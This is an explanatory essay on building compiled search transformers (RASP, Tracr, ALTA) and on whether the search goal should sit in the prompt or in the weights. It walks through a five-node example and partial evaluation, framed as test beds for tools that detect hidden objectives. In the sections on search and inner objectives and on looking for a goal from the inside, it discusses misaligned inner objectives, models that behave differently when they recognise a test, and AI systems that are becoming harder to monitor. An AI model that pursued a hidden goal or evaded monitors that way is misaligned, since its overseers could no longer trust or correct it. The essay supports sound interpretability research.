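# Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights: how a hand-built search transformer should hold its target

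## Compiled transformers, search and inner objectives

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. What it computes depends on its weights (also called parameters), a large collection of numbers that normally come from training on data. After training, nobody can simply read off from the weights which algorithm the network runs. To make a compiled transformer, a person instead writes a short program, and software called a compiler calculates weights that make the network run it.

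Compiled transformers are useful in interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers would like to find goals inside AI systems, along with the search processes that pick steps leading to them. It is hard to tell whether a tool has found a trained model's goal, because nobody knows the right answer. So a researcher can write the search by hand, compile it into a transformer, and test the tool on a network whose goal is known. To build that network, the researcher has to decide where in it to put the goal.

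### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and the network usually adds information about the token's position. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. It works as a kind of memory, since later layers can use what earlier layers added.

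A network's activations are the numbers it computes during a run. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same from run to run.

A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. Given the residual stream x, a head computes an attention pattern, A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), which sets how much each position draws on every other position, and then adds A x W_OV to the stream. W_QK and W_OV are weight matrices, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. MLP layers work on each position separately. A simple one computes ReLU(xW₁)W₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. MLPs often also add biases, which are the same for every input.

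### From a program to weights

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program manipulates sequences that are as long as the input. Element-wise operations change each entry separately, for example by adding 1 to every position number, and correspond to MLP layers. Moving information between positions requires two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head.

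`select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and marks the keys that match each query. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the comparison "less than", the first query matches only the key 0, the second matches 0 and 1, and the third matches all three. For each query, `aggregate` then averages the entries of another sequence at the marked positions, so [10, 20, 30] becomes [10, 15, 20].

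When only one entry is marked, `aggregate` copies it. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a selector that picks the second letter at every position, which turns "hey" into "eee". A network can use this to copy one token from a known place in the prompt to every position.

Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but left calculating the actual weights out of scope. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that calculates them. Its running example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The program marks the x's with the element-wise test `tokens == "x"`, then averages those marks over the current position and all earlier ones. On the input "xacx" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

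Tracr turns a program like this into weights in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph. The tokens and their positions are the starting points, each operation is a node, and the output is the end point.
2. It works out which values each node could take. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite.
3. It translates every node separately, element-wise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads.
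4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable uses, and stacks the blocks into a model. At this point the model is in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension still has a label.
6. It converts the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices.

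The compiled letter counter has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, one holds the x marks and one holds the running fraction. Only two of its four layers, the first MLP and the second attention layer, do anything. The other two are there because attention and MLP layers have to alternate.

Tracr stores a categorical variable with k possible values in k dimensions, exactly one of which holds a 1 (a one-hot encoding). It stores a numerical variable as a number in a single dimension. Tracr's attention heads only accept categorical keys and queries, so if a search transformer has to match its goal against candidate positions by attention, the goal needs a one-hot encoding.

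MLPs with categorical inputs and outputs work as lookup tables. With two inputs, the first layer encodes every possible pair of values and the second looks up the answer for the given pair. A table that takes a current location and a goal, with ten possible values each, has to cover a hundred pairs.

Constants matter a good deal for a goal that never changes. RASP treats a constant as a sequence with the same value at every position. In the compiled network, Tracr supplies constants through an input dimension named `one`, which holds a 1 at every position regardless of the prompt. To add a bias b, an MLP layer multiplies this dimension by a weight of b, so the value of b is stored in the weights.

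A RASP selector may match nothing, but the attention shares from softmax always add up to 1. Tracr therefore requires a special token at the beginning of every input, and uses the same `one` dimension to give that token the highest score when nothing else matches. It also multiplies all attention scores by 100 by default, which makes the shares almost exactly equal among the selected positions and almost zero elsewhere.

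### Ground truth, and the limit on depth

Since the compiler assigned every dimension, its labels can be used to check what an interpretability tool finds. If a tool reports that the letter counter stores the x marks in a certain dimension after the first MLP, anyone can compare that with the labels. Lindner and colleagues compare ordinary interpretability work to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. They note that Conmy and others have already used Tracr to evaluate a method for automatically finding circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation). They also call success on compiled models a minimum bar, since compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones.

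The compiler's account of what a network computes is reliable only while the weights stay as the compiler set them. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting program into a smaller residual stream. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity was around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The network seemed to have switched one variable from a one-hot encoding to a single number. So a builder who trains a compiled network further, say to make it more realistic, has to check again what it computes.

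A bigger restriction for search is that RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input. Weiss and colleagues left them out on purpose, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat an operation as many times as a problem needs. Each `aggregate` also has to sit in a later layer than everything it uses. If each step of a search uses the result of the previous step and takes one attention layer, a network with eight attention layers can look at most eight steps ahead, however simple the maze. A cleverer algorithm might cover more steps per layer, but the builder still has to fix the maximum depth when compiling.

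*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer language and compiler that do allow loops. Every layer uses the same weights, so repeating the loop means running the same layer again, and the program can specify a condition that stops the computation. The paper's simplest example computes whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It advances one position per layer, so an input of length N takes N − 1 layers.

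ALTA also avoids Tracr's exhaustive lookup tables. It stores an MLP as a list of rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that one to this", and needs no entries for combinations that the rules do not mention. One ALTA program translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10^60 possible combinations of values, yet the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. But the program needs many layers, up to 512 for the longest commands. Shaw and colleagues mention test cases for interpretability tools as a possible use. In a hand-built search, ALTA would let the number of steps vary with the problem, so the builder would not have to fix it in advance.

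### Search and inner objectives

The reason to hide a goal in a network is a worry about trained models. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This section uses "search" in that sense, though people can disagree about what it takes for a circuit to qualify, especially one that only ever pursues a single goal.

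The definition concerns internal structure, not behavior. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very effectively but doesn't search for ways to do so. The person who designed the cap did that search earlier.

Training is itself an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. The base objective is the standard it uses to select a model. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, this is usually the expected total reward. The model that training finds might itself be an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. The objective of its search is called the mesa-objective, or inner objective. Programmers write down the base objective, but training selects the inner one by keeping whatever led to good performance on the training data.

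The inner objective can differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door and learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so an agent with either inner objective would succeed. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent with the first objective walks to a door, while an agent with the second walks just as competently to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of closing the gap between the base and inner objectives the inner alignment problem.

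Strictly speaking, a compiled search transformer is not a mesa-optimizer, because training did not produce it and so it has no base objective for its inner objective to differ from. It can still be an "optimizer by design", a phrase Hubinger and colleagues use for TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built in a tree search. They add that one could imagine a less specialized agent learning a similar algorithm. A compiled search stands in for a learned one in the same way, and it is useful because the person who built it knows its objective.

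### Looking for a goal from the inside

In the maze example, an observer could at least build a maze with blue doors and watch. Such a test becomes less reliable once a model can recognize it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that if the model then behaves differently, the results may overstate or understate how often it will misbehave in actual use. Anthropic looked for this in audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), readings of the model's internals in 43% of the transcripts tied an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Monitoring models in use is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests suggest several properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening.

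So researchers also want tools for examining the network itself. One is the probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. Another is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another and check whether the second run's behavior changes to match the first.

Before anyone can try these tools on a hand-built search, its builder has to decide where to put the goal. Lindner and colleagues do not discuss goals, but their letter counter illustrates the choice. It can only count x's, because the instruction "count x" is in the weights of the MLP that marks the x's, and no dimension of the residual stream holds it. A slightly different program could read the letter to count from the first token of the prompt, so the same weights would count x's on one run and a's on the next.

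A search transformer can read its target from a token in the prompt, which the user can change at every run, or have a target fixed in its weights that stays the same across runs. If the network is meant for testing tools for finding hidden objectives, which should the builder choose?

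## A search circuit that reads its goal from the prompt

When the goal comes from the prompt, a network has to identify the token that names the goal before it can search for that goal. A small graph is enough to show both steps. It has five nodes, A to E, and four two-way edges: A–B, A–C, B–D and C–E. The prompt lists the edges, then the start node, then the goal node. The network outputs the first move, which is the start node's neighbor on the path to the goal.

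This example is made up for the comparison. Its program is a sketch that follows the rules of RASP, not a published model or a compiled network.

### Sweeping backward from the goal

The search works backward from the goal, which is the only marked node in round r0. In each later round, every neighbor of a marked node gets a mark, and no node loses its mark.

| Round | Marked nodes, goal D | Marked nodes, goal E |
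|---|---|---|
| r0 | D | E |
| r1 | D, B | E, C |
| r2 | D, B, A | E, C, A |
| r3 | D, B, A, C | E, C, A, B |

The network first moves to whichever neighbor of the start got its mark earliest. Suppose the search starts at A, whose neighbors are B and C. With goal D, B gets its mark in r1 and C only in r3, so the network moves to B. With goal E it is the other way round, so it moves to C.

This works because a node that is k steps from the goal gets its mark in round k. If the start is k steps away, at least one of its neighbors is k − 1 steps away and gets its mark one round earlier.

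The five nodes form a line, D–B–A–C–E, so no two are more than four steps apart. The correct neighbor to move to is therefore at most three steps from the goal, and three rounds cover every start and goal. On the longest routes, between D and E, the first move is forced anyway because each of those nodes has only one neighbor. Three rounds would also be enough for any other connected graph with four edges.

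### The sweep as attention and MLP layers

For the trip from A to D, the prompt is `A B A C B D C E A D`. Counting from 0, positions 0 to 7 hold the edges in pairs, position 8 holds the start and position 9 holds the goal. In RASP-style pseudocode, the program is:

```
# Setup
goal  = aggregate(select(indices, 9, ==), tokens)
start = aggregate(select(indices, 8, ==), tokens)
other = aggregate(select(indices, indices, same_edge), tokens)
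r0    = (tokens == goal)

# Sweep
near  = select(other, tokens, ==)
r1    = r0 or (aggregate(near, r0) > 0)
r2    = r1 or (aggregate(near, r1) > 0)
r3    = r2 or (aggregate(near, r2) > 0)

# First move
marks       = r0 + r1 + r2 + r3
start_marks = aggregate(select(indices, 8, ==), marks)
option      = (other == start) and (marks > start_marks)
move        = aggregate(select(option, true, ==), tokens)
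```

The test `same_edge` pairs position 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 7. This gives each edge position a variable, `other`, that holds the node at the other end of its edge. Positions 8 and 9 aren't part of an edge, so their `other` stays empty.

The selector `near` then finds a node's neighbors. For B it selects positions 0 and 5, which hold A and D, because each has B at the other end of its edge. If the goal is D, then in r0 A has no mark and D has one, so `aggregate` returns an average of 1/2. Any average above zero means that some neighbor has a mark, so B gets one in r1.

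Each round therefore takes one attention layer, which fetches the neighbors' marks, and one MLP layer, which turns the average into a mark. The whole program needs six attention layers if nobody tries to shorten it:

| Attention layer | What it moves | What the next MLP computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal, the start and the other end of each edge | r0 |
| 2 | the neighbors' marks from r0 | r1 |
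| 3 | the neighbors' marks from r1 | r2 |
| 4 | the neighbors' marks from r2 | r3, and the number of rounds in which each node had a mark |
| 5 | the start's count | which positions hold a good first move |
| 6 | the name of the chosen neighbor | nothing |

With goal D, the counts after the sweep are 4 for D, 3 for B, 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for E. Nodes marked earlier have higher counts, so from A the program picks B, the neighbor whose count is higher than A's. If the start and the goal are the same node, or if no path connects them, no neighbor has a higher count than the start and the program returns no move.

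The fifth MLP works out whether a node is a neighbor of the start and also got its mark earlier, so the last attention layer only has to check one variable to choose the move. It would be more natural to test both conditions in a single selector, but Lindner and colleagues do not allow Tracr programs to combine selectors with "and" or "or".

### What happens when one token changes

The first line of the program fills the goal slot, five dimensions set aside for `goal`. When the prompt ends in D, the embedding table puts a 1 in the "D" dimension at position 9. In the first attention layer, one head's W_QK matrix gives position 9 the highest score for every query. Its W_OV matrix copies that token's one-hot encoding into the goal slot, so all ten positions hold "D" there after this layer.

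The first MLP compares the slot with the token at each position. Written as a lookup table, it has 25 entries, one for each pair of nodes, and returns 1 for the five pairs whose nodes are the same. When the slot holds D, the MLP marks positions 5 and 9, where the D tokens are.

If we replace the last token with E and leave the rest of the prompt and all the weights unchanged, the same head copies "E" into the slot at every position, and the same MLP marks positions 7 and 9. The sweep spreads from the other end of the line, and the output changes from B to C.

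The last token can also affect the move only through the slot. Position 9 has no `other`, so `near` never selects it and it can't be an option for the first move. If a program like this gave the last token a second route, such as letting the final layer read position 9 again, the network could give the same answers while part of it bypassed the slot. A builder who plans to experiment on the goal slot should check for such routes.

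Other parts of the prompt can also redirect the network. If the third edge is C–D instead of B–D, the first move from A toward D is to C, though the goal slot still holds D.

### What stays in the weights

Even in this design, much of what makes the network pursue a goal is in its weights. The token D is the goal only when it is at position 9. If D is at position 8 and A is at position 9, D is the start, and the network outputs B as the first step from D to A. The constants 8 and 9 in the program, which are stored in the weights, determine which token is the start and which is the goal.

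The program also encodes the criterion, which is roughly "reach whatever node the slot names, by a shortest path". It appears in the test that marks the goal, the rule that spreads marks to neighbors, and the final comparison, `marks > start_marks`.

If someone flips that last comparison to `marks < start_marks`, then from A, with D as the last token, the network moves to C, away from D. The prompt is the same, the goal slot still holds D after the first layer, and the sweep runs as before. So finding D in the slot does not by itself show that the network's goal is to reach D. One also has to know what the later layers do with the slot.

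Besides the name of a node, a prompt could include a token for "reach" or "avoid". The weights could contain both comparisons and use the token to choose between them. The prompt would then control more of the network's behavior, but the weights would still have to define what the token means, as with any part of the goal that moves into the prompt. Conversely, replacing `goal` with a constant D moves the target into the weights as well.

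### Networks that get a named target

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-built network whose prompt is much like the one above. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, with a marker after each edge. After the edges, it has a question marker, two candidate destinations, another marker and the root, which is the node where the search starts. A graph with m edges takes 3m + 6 tokens. Exactly one candidate can be reached from the root, and the network has to output it.

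The five-node program has exactly four edges, so the start and the goal are always at positions 8 and 9. With a longer list of edges, those positions would change, which is the problem the markers solve. Zhu and colleagues use a building block whose attention depends on the current token and a relative position, so the same weights work for different prompt lengths.

Zhu and colleagues' network has two layers and gets its depth by running them repeatedly. A language model normally picks a token after each run and adds it to the input, but this network adds its output vector directly. They call this vector a continuous thought. One vector can hold many nodes, so the network can extend all its paths by a step in every run. They prove that D of these steps are enough, where D is the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two of its nodes. The best known result for fixed-depth networks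 that write out ordinary tokens is on the order of n² steps for n nodes.

Their search also spreads outward from the root, the opposite direction from the five-node sweep, and the candidates matter when the network chooses its answer. The set of nodes found so far in a forward search can be the same whichever target the prompt names, whereas changing the goal in the backward sweep changes the marks from r0 onward. A builder who wants the goal to shape the whole computation should therefore search backward.

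The map does not have to be in the prompt either. *ALPINE* (2024) analyzes a simplified one-layer transformer that learns to find paths in a graph from training data. The prompt specifies the target, but the weights store the graph. To score possible next nodes, the network adds two rows of learned numbers. The row for the current node reflects which nodes are next to it, and the row for the target reflects which nodes can lead there. A user can change the target on every run but cannot give the network a new graph. The network also learns only the connections between nodes and targets that appeared in training and does not infer the rest. This is a weaker search, if it is search at all, because the second row already stores much of what the five-node program has to compute.

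### A compiled solver whose goal is a formula

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), Pan, Ganesh and colleagues built the most complete example of a compiled search, a network that solves the logic problem 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", each with up to three parts, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

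The prompt encodes the formula as numbers. The clause above becomes `1 -2 3 0`, where the minus sign means "not" and the 0 ends the clause. The network then writes out its search as tokens. It guesses a value for a variable, fills in the values that the guess forces, and backtracks when some clause can no longer be true. Finally, it prints SAT or UNSAT. The construction has 7 layers with 5 attention heads each.

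The formula serves as the goal token here, though calling it a goal is an interpretation. It determines which values count as a solution, and the user can change it for each run. The criterion is that every clause must be true, and one attention head checks this.

For this check, the network encodes each clause, and the values chosen so far, as lists of zeros and ones. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results counts the parts of the clause that are already true. The head uses the negative of this count as the clause's attention score. The first position in the prompt always gets a score of −0.5.

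A formula might have the clauses "x1 or not x2", "not x1 or x3" and "x2 or not x3". If x1 is true and the other variables have no value yet, the first clause has one true part and scores −1. The other two have none and score 0. The highest score is 0, so the head attends to those two clauses and outputs 0, for "not yet solved". If all three variables are true, every clause has one true part and scores −1. The −0.5 at the first position is then the highest score, so the head outputs the value stored there, which is 1.

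So a constant of −0.5 in a weight matrix encodes "every clause". A similar head that finds forced values uses −1.5 instead, so it selects clauses with exactly one part that could still be true. None of these weights depend on the formula.

The network then picks its next token using a ranked list of rules. In the published code, the rule "if every clause is true, print SAT" has weight 16, and the rule for guessing a new variable has weight 1. The prompt cannot change this order. A user who wants a different kind of answer, such as values that make most of the clauses true, would have to express that goal as a new formula whose clauses can all be true together.

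In addition to the proof, Pan and colleagues wrote the program in code resembling NumPy, a Python library for arrays, and compiled it with a tool they call PARAT. They tested the result on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas with 4 to 20 variables, and it got every answer right. Some sets consist of pairs of formulas that differ in a single token, where one has a solution and the other has none, so a network that ignored the details of the formula would fail on them.

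It also used far fewer tokens than the worst-case limit. For 20 variables, the proof gives a limit of about 42 million tokens, but the upper-limit curve that Pan and colleagues report for their test formulas gives about 485. The network can rule out most combinations by filling in forced values, without trying them one by one.

They had first tried to use Tracr but gave up after running into several problems. They needed variables that hold whole lists, which is awkward with Tracr's encodings. A Tracr selector compares one variable with one other, but they often needed several on each side. A lookup table that combines two positions also needs on the order of n³ parameters for a prompt of n tokens. The five-node program is small enough to avoid most of these problems.

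A solver compiled with PARAT only handles formulas up to the size its builder chose, and small errors from softmax attention keep one set of weights from working on ever larger formulas.

### Searches without a named target

Some hand-built networks search without being given a target. In *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) set weights by hand for several textbook algorithms. Much like an ALTA program, a looped transformer reruns the same layers until a stop flag switches on. Breadth-first search, which visits the nearest nodes first, takes 17 layers with 3 attention heads. Depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, takes 15 layers. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths when edges have different lengths, takes 17.

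Unlike standard transformers, these receive the graph as a separate table of connections, which some attention heads multiply with directly. The networks therefore need no extra parameters for larger graphs, although limited numerical precision still restricts how large the graphs can be.

The breadth-first network has no goal slot, because its input gives a start node but no destination. It visits every node it can reach, then returns a list showing which node it reached each one from. For the five-node graph with start A, the list shows that it reached B and C from A, D from B, and E from C. Once the network has finished, anyone who wants to get to D can trace the list back from D to B to A.

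It does have a stopping rule in its weights. One part of the rule computes ReLU(1 − Ω + Ωv/n), where v is the number of visited nodes, n is the total and Ω is a large constant. With Ω = 100 and four of five nodes visited, the expression in brackets is −19, so the result is 0 and the loop continues. Once all five are visited, the result is 1 and the loop stops. A second check handles graphs with unreachable nodes by stopping the breadth-first search once the network has visited every node it has discovered.

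Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also describe a 19-layer network that can run any of the three algorithms, depending on settings in the input. A user can choose between a path with the fewest edges and one with the smallest total length. A "reach or avoid" token would offer a similar choice, and in both cases the weights have to implement every option.

They warn that training would have trouble finding weights like these. The programs depend on sharp if-then switches, and the sharper a switch is, the narrower the region of good weights around it. A trained network may well solve the same problem some other way.

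Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, also hide the map. Their network explores a tree in which a few end points carry rewards. At each step it outputs a node to visit, and the environment adds that node's children to the prompt, along with a score, a noisy estimate of the average reward available below the node. The prompt never identifies the best end point, so the scores are the network's only information about where it is.

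Their simplest search rule is to greedily visit the unvisited node whose parent has the highest score. This takes three layers. The first identifies which nodes in the prompt the network has already visited. The second gives each unvisited node its parent's score, and the third picks the node with the highest score.

Suppose the root scores 0.3 and has children P and Q. The network visits P, which scores 0.1 and has children. Those children inherit 0.1, while Q still has 0.3 from the root, so the network visits Q next. If P had scored 0.6, the network would have visited one of P's children next. Changing one number in the prompt redirects this search, just as changing the goal token redirects the five-node search. But no part of the network holds the target's name, because the prompt does not contain it. Examining the network's activations could reveal the scores and perhaps the rule for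 using them, but not the target.

Kim and colleagues prove that this network exists, and that a 12-layer version can follow more elaborate rules that balance promising branches against unexplored ones. The proof assumes attention that picks only the top-scoring positions, and it replaces the MLPs with arbitrary functions, so the result is further from a working model than the SAT solver is. The same three layers can also search at random. If every score is the same, the network picks among the unvisited nodes with equal probability.

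## A search circuit with its goal fixed in the weights

If every prompt for the five-node network ended in the goal E, the last token would carry no information and the builder could leave it out. The prompt would then be `A B A C B D C E A`, which lists only the edges and the start, so the builder would have to store the goal in the weights.

A builder can fix the goal in the weights in at least three ways. In version 1, a constant writes E into the goal slot on every run. In version 2, the builder merges E into the matrices that used to read the slot, and removes the slot. In version 3, the builder computes the answers in advance and stores them. Like the five-node program, the three versions are illustrations, not published models.

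### Fixing one input of a program

All three are cases of partial evaluation, a technique from computer science. The original program p(g, x) takes the goal g and the rest of the prompt x. A partial evaluator takes the text of p and a value for g, and produces a new program p_g that needs only x. For every x, p_g(x) gives the same result as p(g, x).

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that a mechanical procedure can always do this, a result known as the s-m-n theorem. Kleene was not interested in speed, and Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993) note in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* that his construction made programs slower.

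*Partial Evaluation of Computation Process* (Futamura, 1999; first published in 1971) describes a more useful procedure, which carries out every part of the computation that needs only the fixed values and leaves the rest alone. For example, with x fixed at 1, the function f(x, y) = x(x·x + x + y + 1) + y·y becomes 1·(3 + y) + y·y, which takes one fewer multiplication and two fewer additions. Simplifying the program also takes time, so it saves time overall only if the new program is run often enough.

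Futamura was mainly interested in interpreters, programs that read another program and carry out its instructions. If you fix the program that an interpreter reads and simplify the result, you get a compiled version of that program. A network that reads its goal from the prompt is a bit like an interpreter for programs that are one token long. Recent work on language models includes something like both an interpreter and a compiled program. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) cites tools that compile a whole processor into the language model Qwen3.5-4B, which is something like an interpreter. It also extends one of these tools to embed the calculations of one particular trained network directly, which is something like a compiled program.

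How much specialization simplifies a program depends on which input is fixed. Jones and colleagues use a program that computes xⁿ by repeatedly checking whether n is zero, even or odd. With n fixed at 5, all the checks disappear and x·(x²)² remains. With x fixed at 5 and n unknown, all the checks stay, and the new program is hardly faster. But in one experiment they describe, a program that draws a scene by tracing rays of light ran 8 to 12 times faster after it was specialized to a single scene.

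In the five-node program, the goal alone determines only r0, the first set of marks in the backward sweep, where E is marked and the other four nodes aren't. The next set, r1, also marks E's neighbors, which depend on the edges. So if the edges still come from the prompt, the program still needs all three rounds of the sweep and the final comparison.

### Version 1: a constant in the goal slot

Futamura mentions that the simplest partial evaluator substitutes the fixed values and simplifies nothing. Version 1 does this. The first line of the program becomes `goal = "E"`, and the other lines stay the same.

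In the network, the builder removes the attention head that copied position 9 into the goal slot. Something else must now put a 1 in the slot's "E" dimension at every position before the first MLP runs. The builder can add a head that copies the 1 from Tracr's `one` dimension, which always holds a 1. This head's W_OV matrix has a single nonzero entry, leading from `one` to the slot's "E" dimension. The head can attend to any positions, because it outputs an average and the average of 1s is 1. An ordinary bias or an extra 1 in every row of the embedding table would also work.

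Nothing else changes. After the first attention layer, positions 0 to 8 hold the same numbers as in the original network when E is the last token. The first MLP still has its 25-entry table for comparing tokens with the slot, but it now uses only the five entries for goal E.

The builder should check that the compiler leaves the slot in place. Lindner and colleagues mention that Tracr merges consecutive element-wise operations into one. Setting `goal` to a constant and then testing `tokens == goal` are two such operations, so Tracr may turn version 1 into version 2.

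### Version 2: the goal merged into the matrices

Version 2 simplifies the circuit as far as possible while keeping the graph in the prompt. The test for r0 becomes `tokens == "E"`, like `tokens == "x"` in Tracr's letter counter. Its table now needs five entries.

The same step in matrix form also covers networks that score possible moves. Let t be the one-hot row vector for a token and g the one-hot row vector for the goal. The network can compare them by computing t M gᵀ, where M is the 5 × 5 identity matrix. The result is 1 if the token is the goal and 0 otherwise. If g is fixed, so is M gᵀ, and the builder can calculate it once and store it as a column of weights, w. The test is then t w. For goal E, w is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)ᵀ.

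This works for any matrix M, including one that scores each node by how promising it is as a step toward the goal. Something similar would happen in the path-finding network that *ALPINE* analyzes, which adds a row of numbers for the current node to a row for the target. With a fixed target, the target row is constant, so it becomes a bias on the scores.

The five-node network can be simplified a little more. The embedding table already sets one dimension to 1 wherever the token is E, so there is no need to store r0 separately. Three parts of the network use r0:

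- the attention head that fetches the neighbors' marks for r1
- the MLP that computes r1
- the MLP that adds up the marks at the end of the sweep

All three can read the token dimension for E directly. The network then has no variable that stands for the goal. E is the goal only because these three sets of weights connect to E's token dimension and not to D's.

Version 2 needs slightly less than the original network: one fewer token, one fewer attention head and six fewer dimensions (the five in the slot and the one for r0). It still needs six attention layers, because the first has to find the other end of each edge before the sweep can start. The sweep runs as before.

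Compilers can do this kind of merging automatically. *Sutra* (2026) describes a compiler that folds the constants in a program's source code into the weights of a recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at every step. The paper lists Futamura's partial evaluation among its closest predecessors.

### Version 3: a table of answers

If the graph is fixed as well, the builder can run the whole sweep in advance. With goal E, the counts of marks are always 4 for E, 3 for C, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for D. The start is the only thing left to read from the prompt, and there are only four starts that need a move:

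| Start | First move toward E |
|---|---|
| A | C |
| B | A |
| C | E |
| D | B |

A single MLP can store this table, so the network no longer needs the edges, the rounds or the marks. A table for all five possible goals would have 20 rows, since each goal has four starts.

Jones and colleagues discuss almost the same case, a program that finds a path from A to B in a graph. They fix the graph and the destination and leave the start open. Naive partial evaluation does badly here because an ordinary search begins at the start. If the start is unknown, the evaluator can't run the search in advance, so the new program still has to search. They solve this by rewriting the program so that it first goes through every possible start. In each case all the inputs are known, so the evaluator can find the path in advance. The new program is then a list of rules of the form "if the start is Hamburg,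 take this route to Copenhagen".

The five-node program partly avoids this problem because it searches backward from the fixed goal. The evaluator can therefore finish all three rounds of the sweep without knowing the start. Only the last step, picking a neighbor of the start, depends on it. Running that step for each possible start gives the table.

If the graph can change, though, the table quickly gets too big. Five nodes have ten possible edges, each of which may be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 graphs. For each graph, the table needs four rows for one goal or 20 for all of them:

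| Graphs allowed | Number of graphs | Rows for goal E | Rows for all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the example graph | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| any with four edges | 210 | 840 | 4,200 |
| any on five nodes | 1,024 | 4,096 | 20,480 |

In some of these rows the answer is "no move", because no path leads to the goal. The job is even harder than these numbers make it look, because the prompt can list the same four edges in 24 orders and write each edge in either direction. That makes 384 prompts for every four-edge graph and start, and the network would have to recognize all of them as the same graph before it could use the table.

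With ten nodes, a table for one goal would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ rows, while the sweep would need eight rounds. So searching at run time is worthwhile as soon as the graph varies much, even if the goal stays fixed.

Ordinary programs show the same trade-off. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Jones and colleagues specialize it to a list of eight entries. If the evaluator treats the current position in the list as unknown, the new program has four lines. If it works out every possible position, the program has a separate branch for each of the eight entries. The second program is slightly faster, but its length grows in proportion to the list, while the first gets only one line longer when the list doubles.

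### Why a constant token acts as a bias

Version 1 replaces the goal token with a constant, and it is easy to prove that this changes nothing. Take the original ten-token network and suppose that the last token is always E. In the first attention layer, the head that fills the goal slot adds this to the vector at position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. This head gives all its attention to position 9, so Aᵢ₉ is 1, the other shares are 0, and the sum is x₉ W_OV. Before the first layer, x₉ contains only the embedding of E and the information that this is position 9, so it is the same on every run. The head therefore adds the same vector, b = x₉ W_OV, at every position on every run. The builder can replace the head with a bias of b and delete the token too, because the program gives the token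 no other route to the output.

The proof relies on two things. One is that the token's vector never changes. This is always true in the first layer, but in later layers the vector might have picked up information from the rest of the prompt. A fixed token at the start of the prompt avoids this in most language models, because their tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens.

The other is that the token always gets the same share of attention. Suppose its share is λ(x), which may depend on the rest of the input. The derivation in *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) shows how the head's output splits up. For a single constant token, it is

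(1 − λ(x)) h(x) + λ(x) v

where h(x) is what the head would output without the token and v is the token's own contribution. When λ is 1, only v is left, which is a pure bias. If λ were always 0.2, the builder could add 0.2v as a bias and multiply the head's W_OV by 0.8. But if λ changes with the input, the token also changes how much everything else counts, and no fixed bias can copy that.

In a network compiled with Tracr, λ would be effectively 1. The position the head selects gets an attention score of 100, the special token at the start of the input gets 50, and all others get 0. After softmax, the goal token's share is less than 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²², which is too small to matter in ordinary computer arithmetic.

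Trained networks are usually not so neat. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that for almost any constant prefix, no choice of a standard attention head's own weights reproduces the prefix's effect. An input of a single token shows why. Without a prefix, all the head's attention goes to that token, so the output is a linear function of the token's vector, plus perhaps a constant. With a prefix, attention is split between the token and the prefix in proportions that depend on the token, so the output no longer has this form.

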